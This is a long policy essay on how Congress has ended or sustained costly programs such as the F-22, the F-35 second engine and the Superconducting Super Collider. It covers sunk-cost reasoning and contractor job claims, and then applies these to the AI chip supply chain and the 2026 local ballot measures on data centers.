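Stopgap spending laws had funded the engine since October 2010. On March 24, 2011, the Pentagon ordered the companies to stop work. The final spending law, signed on April 15, contained no money for the engine, and the Pentagon terminated the program ten days later.

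### An attempt to keep the engine restartable

General Electric and Rolls-Royce tried to continue with their own money. In May 2011 the House passed a defense policy bill that would have required the Pentagon to store the F136 engines and tools so that development could restart later, and to let the companies use them for further work at no cost to the government. The provision could have kept the F136 ready to be revived, as continued test flights had done for the B-1.

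The administration objected that it would have to store more than 250,000 pieces of property held by hundreds of suppliers. It also threatened to veto the final bill if it revived the engine. The Senate's version would have banned new spending on the F136 and stopped the companies from later charging their private development costs to other government contracts.

The companies gave up on December 2, before Congress finished the bill. The final version required only that the Pentagon plan for the use, storage or disposal of the property. Two of the world's largest engine makers were willing to pay for the work for only about seven months when they had no realistic prospect of selling engines to the government.

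The Pentagon's cost analysts had estimated in 2007 that about 200 General Electric engineers would be unable to transfer their military engine skills to the company's commercial business. The Institute for Defense Analyses doubted that any supplier would leave the industry. These assessments predicted some damage, but not much. General Electric also still had other military engines to build and a large airline business, so it was hard to argue that the country would lose the ability to make jet engines.

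### What beat the defenders

No head of a military service fought for any of the three projects at the end. The Navy itself terminated the A-12, the Air Force's leaders recommended against more F-22s, and the service chiefs preferred a single F-35 engine. Similarly, the Air Force's chief of staff accepted Carter's decision to stop B-1 production in 1977. By contrast, the Marines' commandant kept telling Congress that he needed the Osprey, and the Navy's top officer openly pressed for the F/A-XX.

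Losing a sponsor probably did the most damage to these projects, but that loss was not always independent of the other causes. Gates had replaced the Air Force's leaders before he asked the service to accept 187 fighters. Service leaders may also stop defending a program because they expect to lose it or want the money for something else. The F136 shows that Congress can keep a project going for years without any service's support, at least while the yearly cost is modest.

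The veto threat mattered most for the F-22. Obama made a similar threat over the second engine in 2010, but he had already accepted money for it in the fiscal 2010 budget while refusing the seven fighters. Legislators therefore had less reason to believe he would reject a defense bill over the engine, and the House kept the money that year. A veto threat seems to work when the president picks one program to fight over and has influential members of the other party on his side. Veto threats played no part in ending the A-12, because the Navy could end a failing contract without asking Congress.

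Replacement work also weakened the F-22's defenders more than any other factor. Lockheed and Pratt & Whitney could expect far more business from the F-35 than from a few additional F-22s. General Electric had no similar military contract to turn to, and neither did the A-12's builders in January 1991, although the Navy hired McDonnell Douglas to develop the Super Hornet the following year. So the companies that lost the most did not always have the programs that were easiest to stop.

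The second engine was stopped because the coalition against it grew. Pratt & Whitney gave legislators in several states a local reason to vote for the cut, and the administration and the new members supplied most of the rest of the majority. General Electric's supporters had won for four years when only the Pentagon opposed them, but they lost once a rival company, the president and enough budget-cutters in both parties opposed them too.

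## The Superconducting Super Collider and sunk costs

The government stopped the A-12 and the F-35's second engine after spending billions of dollars on them. Defenders of a threatened program often warn that stopping would waste the money already spent. Past spending did not save the Superconducting Super Collider, a civilian particle accelerator in Texas, which Congress ended in October 1993 after about $2 billion of spending and almost 15 miles of tunneling. Another civilian project, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, was a barge route through Mississippi and Alabama. In 1981, senators defending it openly cited the money already invested as a reason to continue. The waterway survived by two votes, and the Army Corps of Engineers finished it.

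### Past spending and the cost to complete

Suppose a project has cost $10 billion so far and will be worth $8 billion when it is finished. Whether to finish it depends on how much more it needs:

| | Needs $5 billion more | Needs $9 billion more |
|---|---|---|
| Result of finishing, counted from today | Gain of $3 billion | Loss of $1 billion |
| Result of finishing, counted from the start | Loss of $7 billion | Loss of $11 billion |
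| Result of stopping, counted from the start | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $10 billion |

Finishing is right in the first case and wrong in the second. The $10 billion already spent is gone either way, so the amount doesn't affect which choice is right.

Termination costs do affect the choice, because the government can still avoid them. If stopping the second project meant paying $2 billion in penalties, the government should finish it and lose $1 billion instead.

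Past spending can also matter indirectly, through the progress it has bought. The first project would have cost $15 billion and been worth $8 billion, so the government should never have started it. But once the first $10 billion has reduced the remaining cost to $5 billion, the government should finish it. Someone who says "we have come too far to stop" may be making a sound point about how little is left to pay. But people say the same thing about projects that have already cost a great deal and are still far from finished. Distinguishing the two cases requires an honest estimate of the remaining cost, and that estimate usually comes from the people running the project.

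### The collider's rising price

The collider was to occupy an underground ring 54 miles around, about 30 miles south of Dallas. Nearly 10,000 magnets would steer two beams of protons around it in opposite directions and into each other, so physicists could study the basic forces and particles of nature. Ronald Reagan endorsed the project in January 1987.

| Date | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|
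| 1987 | $4.4 billion, or $5.3 billion with expected inflation |
| 1989 | $5.9 billion |
| January 1991 | $8.25 billion |
| June 1993 | More than $11 billion |

In 1989 a top Energy Department official said the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to *Looking Back* (1993), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics. The department's own estimate passed that figure within two years.

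*Federal Research* (Rezendes 1993), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee, explained the last increase. The 1991 estimate had left out about $1.2 billion in costs such as land, particle detectors and running the smaller feeder accelerators before the collider started up. President Bill Clinton's budget then proposed spending less each year, which would delay completion by three years and add at least $1.6 billion, mostly for inflation and overhead. The laboratory calculated that if federal funding stayed at $550 million a year, it could not finish the collider under its existing construction plan.

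Nearly three years of work barely reduced the amount needed to finish the collider. In January 1991, with the omitted items included, it needed at most about $9.5 billion more. By October 1993 the government and the state of Texas had spent about $2 billion, and the collider still needed about $9 billion. More than 80 percent of the project remained, including much of the riskiest work, such as mass-producing the magnets.

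Stopping cost much less than finishing. In March 1994 the Energy Department estimated that termination would cost $568 million, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1994). Texas was also demanding a refund of $539 million. Even if the government had paid Texas in full, stopping would have cost about $1.1 billion, roughly an eighth of what finishing required. No one could say whether the physics was worth the additional $8 billion, since discoveries have no market price. Representative Sherwood Boehlert of New York, who helped lead the opposition, granted that the collider was good science but said it was not affordable.

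### How the collider lost the House

According to Westfall's *The Site Contest for Fermilab*, twenty-five states had competed for the collider when the Energy Department chose Texas on November 10, 1988. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who campaigned for the project, recalled a senator predicting that support for it would fall from all hundred senators to two once the site was chosen (quoted in Jacobs 2012). Weinberg thought this was not far wrong.

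The votes show a slower and smaller decline. In June 1989, seven months after Texas won, the House refused by 330 to 93 to reduce the collider's funding, according to Voteview. In AIP's *Back from the Precipice* (1993), the roll call for September 1993 lists 57 senators from 39 states who voted to keep the project. The House was the chamber that turned against it, as Voteview's records and two other AIP bulletins, *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (1993) and *Back to the Precipice* (1993), show:

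| Date | Chamber | For the collider | Against | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 28, 1989 | House | 330 | 93 | Voteview |
| July 10, 1991 | Senate | 62 | 37 | Voteview |
| June 17, 1992 | House | 181 | 232 | Voteview |
| August 3, 1992 | Senate | 62 | 32 | Voteview |
| June 24, 1993 | House | 150 | 280 | AIP |
| September 30, 1993 | Senate | 57 | 42 | AIP |
| October 19, 1993 | House | 143 | 282 | AIP |

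Losing the site probably made legislators from the other 24 states less willing to defend the collider once it was in trouble. But that does not explain why the House waited until 1992 to turn against the project. By then the official price had risen 40 percent from the 1989 figure, and a 1990 budget agreement had forced domestic programs to compete for limited funds. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan 2000) also emphasizes the end of the Cold War, which changed the country's priorities for science.

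Informed observers expected the growing investment to protect the project. In May 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *Costly Super Collider Angers Panel* (1991) suggested that the collider might have "an all-but-unstoppable momentum" because it already employed 1,100 people and had awarded 8,500 contracts in 43 states. But the contracts totaled just over $100 million, about $12,000 each. In April 1992, GAO's *Federal Research* (1992) predicted that Congress would become more likely to continue the project as spending increased and construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries did not contribute. The House voted to stop the project two months later. The vote also surprised opponents, who had counted fewer than 200 votes a few days earlier, according to AIP (1992).

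The 1992 election then brought in many new members who had promised to cut spending. Of the 113 newcomers who voted, 81 opposed the collider in what AIP called the key House vote. But even without the newcomers' votes, the collider would have lost by about 200 to fewer than 120.

The Senate provided the full $640 million that Clinton had requested for fiscal 1994. The negotiators from the two chambers were all appropriators who supported the collider, and they kept its House opponents out of the conference and approved the same amount. Appropriators were powerful enough to rescue the F/A-XX in 2026, but in 1993 their tactics backfired. On October 19 the House refused to let them avoid a direct vote on the collider, then instructed its negotiators to terminate it. Within days the conference committee gave in and redirected the $640 million to closing the project, as another AIP bulletin reported.

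Supporters of the collider based their case partly on past spending. Senator Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, its main defender in the Senate, said that "we cannot afford to turn our backs on this project at this point", according to American Banker's *Bumpers tries last minute move to squash collider funds*. In the House, Norman Mineta of California warned that abandoning the collider would damage the government's credibility with other countries and with scientists. This was a better argument than sunk costs, because a damaged reputation would make future projects harder. But foreign governments had contributed only about $15 million of the $1.7 billion the Energy Department wanted, so few partners had much to lose.

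The opponents did not separate past from future spending either, which can make an argument for stopping look stronger than it is. Boehlert and others attacked an $11 billion project, but the House could save only the remaining $9 billion or so, minus the cost of stopping. The price McCain quoted for the F-22 in 2009 also included money already spent.

### The waterway that Congress finished

Congress authorized the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway in 1946, and the Corps of Engineers began building it in 1971. Its 232 miles would give barges on the Tennessee River a shorter route to the Gulf of Mexico. The estimated cost rose from $323 million in 1970 (Encyclopedia of Alabama, *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway*) to $1.96 billion by May 1981 (GAO 1981).

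In 1980 the Senate rejected a proposal to cut the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway's funding for the next year, 37 to 52, according to *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway* (1980), a scorecard from the League of Conservation Voters, which opposed the project. Charles Percy of Illinois and Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York tried again in November 1981 and lost, 46 to 48. Jeremiah Denton of Alabama told the Senate that ending a project with $1.1 billion invested would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars", and Jim Sasser of Tennessee called it "a serious waste of funds already invested".

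By March 1981, according to its own figures, the Corps had committed $981 million of the $1.78 billion it expected to spend, which left about $800 million. It had also opened a 114-mile section to limited traffic. Denton and Sasser could have avoided the sunk cost fallacy by arguing from these figures that an $800 million waterway is much easier to justify than a $2 billion one.

The opponents disputed those figures. They put the total cost above $3 billion and the savings from stopping at $1.6 billion, according to LCV's *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway* (1981). If finishing the waterway had added, say, $1.2 billion to its value, finishing would have been worthwhile by the Corps's estimate but not by the opponents'. Citing the $1.1 billion already invested does not settle whose estimate was right.

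The Corps finished in 1984 at a total cost of almost $2 billion, so its estimate of the remaining cost proved closer than the opponents'. But the economic benefits never reached the level it had forecast. Finishing was a mistake only if those benefits were worth less than the last $800 million, and even traffic below the forecasts might have been worth that much.

Like the collider, the waterway lost support as spending grew. Its margin in the Senate fell from 15 votes to 2 in about a year, although an election in between changed the membership. Both declines are the opposite of what GAO predicted in 1992, but they do not prove that sunk costs had no influence, since support might have fallen even faster without them.

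### Theater tickets and a radar-evading plane

*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), the best-known psychological study of the subject, opens with Denton's and Sasser's statements. It examines whether people continue an effort because they have already invested in it, even when the investment should make no difference.

In their most realistic experiment, they had the university's theater charge its first 60 season-ticket buyers $15, $13 or $8, chosen at random. They excluded six buyers who had bought tickets as couples, because couples would decide together whether to go. The other 54 held the same tickets, so they should have been equally likely to use them whatever they had paid.

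| Price paid | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People who had paid full price used more tickets during the first half of the season than people who got a discount. In the second half, the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Each group had fewer than 20 people. A $2 discount reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount did, but if the amount spent drove attendance, the larger discount should have had more effect. Any discount may have made the plays seem less worth seeing.

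The other experiments used questionnaires. In one, students imagined running an airline company that had spent most of a $10 million research budget on a plane that radar could not detect. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last $1 million to finish the plane. Other students had the same amount to spend and faced the same competitor but had not started a plane, and only 10 of 60 said they would begin one.

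A $1 million plane might sound inferior to a $10 million plane, so Arkes and Blumer tried another version in which starting from nothing would cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. The groups still differed in more than past spending, because only the students with the nearly finished project could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Some of them may have been responding sensibly to the low cost of completing it. That is a weak reason to finish when a competitor has a better plane, but the experiment does not fully separate the sunk-cost fallacy from the legitimate case for finishing.

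Arkes and Blumer acknowledged that their more complicated stories allowed other explanations, and they trusted simpler tests more. In one, students were asked to imagine that they had bought nonrefundable tickets for two ski trips on the same weekend and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more than the $100 trip. Of the 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip. When a professor gave the question to a class that had recently covered sunk costs, about a third chose the more expensive trip, the same share as among students who had never taken economics.

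Legislators spend other people's money, so the most relevant version of the plane story may be the one in which students did not run the company. In that version, 37 of 58 students would finish the plane, compared with 2 of 37 who would start one. That majority for finishing was smaller than the one among students who imagined running the company themselves.

Arkes and Blumer thought that people continue because stopping would mean admitting they had wasted money. In *Revisiting the psychology of waste*, Zhu and Feldman (2025) repeated three later studies by Arkes on the wish to avoid waste and got the original result in two. In one of those two, participants rated minimizing waste as their most important reason. In the third study, the story did not change participants' sense of waste as intended, so it was a poor test of the idea. Another replication examined whether sunk costs matter less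 when people have invested time instead of money. Chambers (2023), who assessed it for the review service Peer Community in Registered Reports, judged the results mixed.

If people continue projects mainly to avoid admitting waste, newcomers should find it easier to stop a project than those who approved it. The collider vote fits this only loosely. About 72 percent of new House members voted against the collider, compared with just under two-thirds of the others, but the newcomers had also campaigned on cutting spending, which may explain some of the difference.

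### How advocates use past spending

Someone who knows that a half-built project is hard to stop can try to reach that point before opponents organize. Arkes and Blumer quoted a nuclear industry executive who described this strategy in 1981. He said that the industry should start building plants quietly, and that by the time protesters challenged the licenses, there would be so much steel and concrete in the ground that "no one in their right mind will stop us".

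A low first estimate serves the same purpose. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an officer recalled that around 1975 a civilian employee had proposed in a memo that the waterway's stated cost be kept under $1 billion, for fear of how Congress would react. The officer had not known about the memo and told both chambers that the estimate was over $1 billion. The collider's managers also left known costs out of their total, though the Energy Department said it had always estimated accelerator costs this way. Whatever the motive, a low estimate makes a project easier to start, and by the time the true cost emerges, the remaining cost may be less than the full cost would have been at the start.

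This strategy works only if spending advances the project faster than its price rises. The waterway's builders had managed that by 1981, but the collider's never did, and its defenders were still asking for about $9 billion when the House ended the project.

Legislators also seem to apply the sunk-cost argument selectively. Sasser, who had warned in 1981 against wasting the money invested in a waterway that would serve his state, voted in September 1993 to terminate the collider. Moynihan had tried to stop the waterway after the Corps had committed more than half the money, but he voted to keep the collider when over 80 percent of the work remained. Both men could have had good reasons for treating the projects differently, since the two promised different benefits.

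Arkes and Blumer recognized that the waterway's supporters might have had other motives, but noted that the senators had chosen to argue from sunk costs, apparently because they expected it to persuade. Persuading other members was probably the argument's main role in Congress. Local benefits gave Denton and Sasser a reason to defend the waterway, and the money already spent gave them an argument to use with senators from other states. In 1981 keeping just two of those senators on their side was enough to change the outcome, whereas in 1993 the collider's defenders would have had to change about 70 votes in the House.

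## Whether spreading contracts wins votes

Wide supplier networks don't reliably protect projects. Congress stopped both the F-22, which had suppliers in 44 states, and the collider, which had contractors in 43. The best-known argument that such networks are powerful comes from Franklin Spinney, who spent decades as an analyst in the office of the secretary of defense.

### Front loading and political engineering

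Spinney (1990) described a two-step strategy. First, in what Pentagon staff call front loading, officials request a modest sum to start a weapon and play down its later costs. Then, in political engineering, they spread the jobs and profits over as many important congressional districts as possible. By the time the true cost emerges, voters in those districts depend on the work, and their representatives find the weapon hard to oppose. Spinney thought the strategy also favored complicated weapons, because their costs are easier to understate and their many parts require many subcontracts.

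The F-18, a Navy fighter, is one of Spinney's clearest examples of a low first estimate. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Spinney (2002) compared the Pentagon's successive five-year plans for the aircraft with what happened. The plans called for 150 to 200 fighters a year, but the Navy never bought more than 84. Budget cuts could not explain the shortfall, because the program received more money than planned in each of its first six years of production. The fighters cost more than the Pentagon had predicted. Spinney argued that unbiased forecasts would sometimes be too high, whereas early forecasts for major weapons were almost always too low. This is good evidence of bias, but it doesn't show whether planners were optimistic or meant to mislead Congress.

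At least one official described front loading as deliberate. In December 1982 Navy Secretary John Lehman said it was "too late" to stop the Navy's expansion to 600 ships because the administration had "front-loaded" the budget, but by 1990 the military was planning for only 488. Over fiscal years 1983 through 1987, Congress gave the Pentagon $305 billion less than Ronald Reagan's first five-year plan had assumed. Yet in those years the government canceled only one major weapon, an air defense gun that performed badly, and mostly bought other weapons more slowly. If political engineering was at work, it did more to prevent programs from being canceled than to prevent them from being cut back.

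The B-2 stealth bomber followed a similar course. In July 1989, as some legislators began organizing to cancel it, its builder, Northrop, released previously classified figures showing work on the bomber in 46 states and 383 of the 435 congressional districts. Representative Ron Dellums, who later helped defend the Osprey, accused the B-2's backers of selling it geographically, "like a piece of meat".

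Having suppliers in 88 percent of congressional districts did not give the B-2 bomber a reliable majority in the House. In the summer of 1990 the House refused to fund any additional B-2s, and the Senate halved the administration's request. The Pentagon had by then reduced its own plan from 132 bombers to 75, and the Air Force ended up with 21. The Soviet threat was fading, which weakened the case for the aircraft. The contracts may still have helped prevent outright cancellation.

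### How companies count jobs

Lockheed Martin makes the largest such claim today, for the F-35 fighter. Its *Economic Impact* page credits the program with more than 290,000 American jobs in 49 states and Puerto Rico, and gives the number of suppliers as both 1,650 and 1,900. Elsewhere the company puts the total at 317,000 jobs, 84,000 direct and 233,000 indirect. Indirect jobs include those that arise when the program's employees spend their wages, which could include a waiter's job in Fort Worth.

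AeroDynamic Advisory, a consulting firm, checked Lockheed's method in *Evaluating the Economic Impact of the F-35*. Lockheed gave the firm its spending data for direct suppliers. The firm also estimated spending by the companies that supply those suppliers, down to a fourth tier, and added maintenance and training. It calculated $34 billion a year in direct activity, then used a standard multiplier to add $38 billion in indirect activity. The $72 billion total measures the business connected with the F-35. To estimate what the economy would lose without the fighter, one would have to subtract what the same workers and money would produce instead.

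William Hartung, a critic of military spending, examined Lockheed's earlier claim of 125,000 F-35 jobs in 46 states. He wrote in *Playing the Defense Jobs Card Isn't Working Anymore* (2014) that his own count was about half as high, with more than half of those jobs in Texas and California. He objected that Lockheed assumed too many indirect jobs for each direct one. A Lockheed spokesman replied that the company used methods accepted by industry and leading economists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lockheed exaggerates number of jobs on F-35 program, new report says* (2014). Lockheed counted almost three indirect jobs per direct job at the time, and its later total of 317,000 implies nearly the same ratio.

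Even the contractors' figures imply that few places depend heavily on the F-35. In Axios' *These states have the most F-35 fighter jet jobs* (2025), which used those figures, New Hampshire had the most F-35 jobs per capita of any state, at 319 per 100,000 residents, including indirect jobs.

### Where the subcontract money goes

Better data have become available since 2011, when federal rules began requiring most prime contractors to report their subcontracts. *Subcontracting in Federal Spending* (Park, Zhou and Zubairy, 2025) linked about 1.4 million military subcontracts to their prime contracts. In 71 percent of cases, the prime contractor and subcontractor were in different states. Spinney was right that the work is spread widely, but politics is only one possible reason. Prime contractors need specialized parts, and federal rules push them to share work with small businesses. Prime contractors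 were also more likely to hire nearby companies than distant ones, as one would expect if ordinary business considerations mattered.

One of the study's examples shows how little money can put a state on a supplier map. In 2016 Boeing, in St. Louis, received an $88 million contract for aircraft structural parts. It kept about $66 million and passed about $22 million to subcontractors. The ten largest subcontractors were in eight other states, so a map of Boeing and these ten companies would show nine states. The only one of the ten in Pennsylvania received $480,402. On the map, Pennsylvania would look the same as Missouri, where Boeing kept almost 140 times as much.

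Park and colleagues also estimated how many jobs the money creates. They used each county's share of military work early in the period to predict how much it would gain or lose as national military spending changed. Simply comparing counties could mislead, because a county's economy or political connections might affect how much military work it gets. A local recession or lobbyist is unlikely to change national spending.

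An analysis of county data from 2011 to 2024 found that prime contracts added one job for one year for every $200,000 to $300,000 spent. For subcontracts, the cost was about $900,000 after four years, and the effect in the first three years was too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, the Pennsylvania subcontract would have paid for about half a job for one year.

Part of the reason is that most subcontract money goes to manufacturers and to companies with at least 50 employees, which tend to hire fewer people when they win a contract. This accounts for only 30 to 40 percent of the gap between prime contracts and subcontracts. Park and colleagues suggest that subcontractors also hesitate to hire because their orders are less dependable than a prime contractor's.

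These results weaken the idea that spreading subcontracts widely creates many grateful voters. They are weaker evidence about how hard a supplier will fight to keep its orders. A factory that hired nobody when it won a subcontract may still lay people off when it loses one, and its owner can call a member of Congress whether or not there are layoffs.

### Contracts, party and ideology

Political scientists usually test the theory by comparing legislators' votes with the military work in their states or districts. The main difficulty is that places with military work may elect more hawkish legislators anyway. Suppose 100 senators vote on a bomber, and half of them come from states with bomber contracts:

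| Senators | Hawks voting yes | Doves voting yes | Total voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from states with contracts | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 34 |
| 50 from states without contracts | 16 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 22 |

In both groups, 80 percent of hawks and 20 percent of doves voted yes, so the contracts made no difference, even though they seem to have won 12 votes. To avoid crediting contracts with votes that ideology explains, researchers compare legislators with similar views, typically by including a measure of ideology in a statistical model.

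Ray (1981), in *Defense Department Spending and "Hawkish" Voting in the House of Representatives*, separated two possible effects of contracts. They might lead a legislator to defend the local project, or to become more favorable to military spending in general. Ray considered the first effect almost certain when enough jobs were at stake. He cited Representative Robert Leggett of California, who was eager to cut military spending but said he would not end a submarine contract that employed 8,000 people in his district. The evidence for the second effect was weak. Earlier studies had found that senators from states with a lot of military work were only slightly more hawkish, and tests in the House had found little support for the theory.

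Later studies of particular weapons also found that ideology mattered more than contracts. Richard Fleisher's 1985 study found this for Senate votes on the B-1, and James Lindsay's 1990 study found it for votes on strategic weapons. In his 1991 book on defense contracting, Kenneth Mayer also doubted that companies could win votes for major weapons by spreading subcontracts.

Benjamin Fordham accepted that this was the usual finding but thought researchers had defined economic interests too narrowly. In *Economic interests and congressional voting on security issues* (2008), he examined key Senate votes from 1947 through 2000 on military resources, intervention and foreign aid. He argued that a state can benefit from the goals of military policy as well as from military contracts. For example, a state that relies on exports may want a strong navy to protect shipping even if it builds no ships.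 Fordham also pointed out that the effect of ideology on these votes had changed greatly over time, so a result from one period may not hold in another. His argument gives economic interests a larger role but offers little support for political engineering, because a contractor cannot create an interest in foreign trade by moving a subcontract.

Rebecca Thorpe's 2014 book on the politics of military spending distinguishes places that receive military money from places that depend on it. A large city may receive billions of dollars and still have many other employers, while a rural area may depend on one factory. Thorpe found that legislators from dependent areas were more likely to support military spending, even when their party or ideology would suggest opposing it. If this also holds for AI, the number of states with AI suppliers will matter less than the number of places that depend on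 those suppliers.

The 2009 vote on the F-22 fits Thorpe's account. All six senators from Georgia, Connecticut and Washington, which had some of the most important work, voted for the fighter, compared with 34 of the other 92 who voted, or 37 percent. Local work also seems to have outweighed ideology for a few senators elsewhere. Hartung noted that Dianne Feinstein and Barbara Boxer, liberal Democrats from California, voted for the F-22, while several Republicans who wanted to cut spending voted against it. Before the vote, 44 senators had signed letters asking the president to save the fighter, which was politically much safer than opposing him on the floor, where it received only 40 votes.

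Votes on NASA offer some evidence for a stronger local effect. Machay and Steinberg (2020), in *NASA Funding in Congress*, studied five contested House votes between 1991 and 2015. They tested whether members were more likely to support a bill if their state had a NASA center, more space industry jobs or more NASA contracts per resident. They concluded that local benefits can play an important role, particularly when a bill lacks broad bipartisan support. Five votes are a small sample, and one of the bills barely affected NASA's funding. They also cite earlier research showing that a dozen Republicans who had supported the space station under George H. W. Bush voted against it under Bill Clinton, while 13 Democrats switched the other way. The president's party apparently mattered more to these members than any space work in their districts.

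### Decisions that never reach a vote

Roll calls cover only a small part of what Congress decides. According to Machay and Steinberg, Congress sent 25 space measures to the president over about 25 years. The Senate recorded no individual votes on any of them, and the House did so on only eight. Military programs can also go without a separate vote, as the F/A-XX did. A study of floor votes would miss any influence that local jobs had on the appropriators who rescued the F/A-XX. It therefore helps to study committees too, as Lindsay did in *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* for the Trident submarine and three missile programs.

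Opponents who expect to lose may also never offer an amendment, so a weapon whose suppliers have already secured a comfortable majority may never come to a vote. Votes are more likely on weapons whose support is in doubt, and researchers who study only those votes may underestimate how much contracts affect support.

Comparing legislators with similar views can also hide part of the effect. If years of military work make a district's representative more hawkish, the contracts have changed votes by changing the representative's ideology, and a statistical model that holds ideology constant will leave that out. A very wide supplier network also makes comparison difficult. When 46 states have B-2 work, only four are left to compare them with, so researchers need to know how much work each place has.

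A small effect can also decide a close vote. In September 1977 the House voted to end B-1 production by three votes. If two members had switched to the bomber's side, the result would have been reversed, and no statistical study could reliably detect an effect on two members out of 401.

Researchers can overestimate or underestimate how many votes contracts win, depending on where companies place the work. If a company places work where legislators already favor its weapon, the contracts will seem to have won votes that the weapon would have received anyway. If it places work where legislators have doubts, it may win some of them over, but legislators with contracts may still look no more supportive than the rest.

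The new B-21 bomber shows how hard it is to tell why a company chose a location. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bomber Districts Alert* reported that in 2016 the Air Force named seven of the bomber's main suppliers and where they would work. POGO's *Business as Usual Building a New Bomber*, an analysis by a group that campaigns against Pentagon waste, matched all seven suppliers to members of the committees that oversee or fund the military. BAE Systems, for example, would work in New Hampshire, whose senators both sat on the Armed Services Committee. POGO considered this political engineering.

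But several of these suppliers had obvious qualifications. Pratt & Whitney already made engines for the F-22 and F-35, and Orbital ATK's plant in Dayton had built antennas for the B-2. *The Arsenal of Democracy* (Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf, 2017), a study of World War II contracts, also found that a state's industrial capacity in 1939 and its ability to build aircraft strongly predicted how much contract money it received, while political considerations were at best secondary. The war was an emergency, so contractors may be freer to weigh politics in peacetime.

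The match between suppliers and committees could also arise because legislators from places with military factories seek seats on the committees that control military spending. Machay and Steinberg noted a similar pattern for NASA, where states with strong aerospace industries were overrepresented on the space subcommittees. If legislators do seek seats for this reason, a factory can gain an advocate on those committees even if its contracts never change a floor vote.

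## Where AI's suppliers are and how voters treat data centers

Most of the companies that build an American fighter have American factories, so their owners and workers can call a member of Congress, but many of frontier AI's most important suppliers are abroad. Data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, are the part of the industry that reaches the most American communities. In November 2026, voters in ten states voted on local ballot measures about data centers and opposed the industry almost everywhere.

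### From chip design to data center

| Link in the chain | Main locations | Spread across American states? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Mostly California | Little |
| Chip fabrication | Mostly Taiwan, with some in Arizona | Little |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | Netherlands | Little |
| High-speed memory | Mostly South Korea | Little |
| Servers | Taiwanese companies' plants in Asia, Mexico and Texas | Little |
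| Power equipment | American factories and imports, including from China | Moderately |
| Construction | Wherever a data center is going up | Widely |
| Data centers | Many states, with large clusters in Virginia and Texas | Widely |

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, and a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the circuit-printing machines. Barnett argues that this helps governments that want to restrain AI, because they have few factories to monitor. It also means that few members of Congress have such a factory in their districts. Engineers in Taiwan might lose as much from a pause as engineers in Arizona, but they don't vote in congressional elections.

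Some power equipment also comes from abroad. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that the American building boom depended on Chinese electrical parts. Other outlets then claimed that half of the data center capacity planned for that year would be late or canceled. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) disputed this in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centers project by project.

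Even data center capacity is unevenly spread across the states. SemiAnalysis, which measures capacity by the electricity data centers can use, expects 13 states, not counting Virginia and Mississippi, to receive 70 percent of the capacity added in 2028 (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*).

AI companies claim that their projects create many jobs, as Lockheed does for the F-35. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners said that Stargate, their data center program, would create hundreds of thousands of American jobs. Such totals seem high given how few people work in a data center.

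### Jobs and taxes

Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In 2024, its legislature's research office, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that about 1,500 people work on a typical data center at the height of construction, but only about 50 work there full time once it opens. At that rate, 100,000 permanent jobs would require 2,000 data centers, so the Stargate total must consist mostly of construction work and indirect jobs. The largest AI campuses have several buildings and employ more people, but their workforces probably shrink just as sharply after construction.

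A legislator defending a finished data center can point to few jobs. General Electric had about 800 people working on the F-35's second engine at one Ohio plant, and Congress ended that program anyway. A pause on training might not even eliminate the data center's 50 jobs, because the owner could keep the computers running for users.

Tax revenue gives some local governments a stronger reason to defend the industry. They collect property tax on the buildings and often on the computers inside. The commission found that the industry supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with the most established data center markets. A county that gets almost a third of its revenue this way resembles the dependent places Rebecca Thorpe studied, whose legislators supported military spending even when doing so went against their party or ideology.

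State governments often give up sales tax to attract data centers. Virginia's exemption was worth $928 million to companies in fiscal 2023. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the Texas exemption will cost close to $3.3 billion (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). So the county with the data center may gain while taxpayers elsewhere in the state pay for the tax break, and a neighboring town may get the noise without the revenue.

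### The ballot measures of November 3, 2026

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reported that CNBC counted 41 local data center measures up for a vote in 10 states. The election reference site Ballotpedia found that voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. Another tracker counted 45 measures and also found only one industry win.

Ohio had 21 of the data center measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Voters nationwide approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoria. Voters also rejected proposals that would have helped developers. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, about 80 percent voted against rezoning land for a data center, according to Rogelberg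 (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*.

Of the 38 measures Ballotpedia had identified for the year by September, nine were advisory and not legally binding, according to *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026). Citizen petitions had put 31 of the 38 on the ballot. The votes therefore came mostly from places where opponents had already organized, and the results might have been less lopsided in a random sample of towns. But a Gallup poll published in May found that about 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their area.

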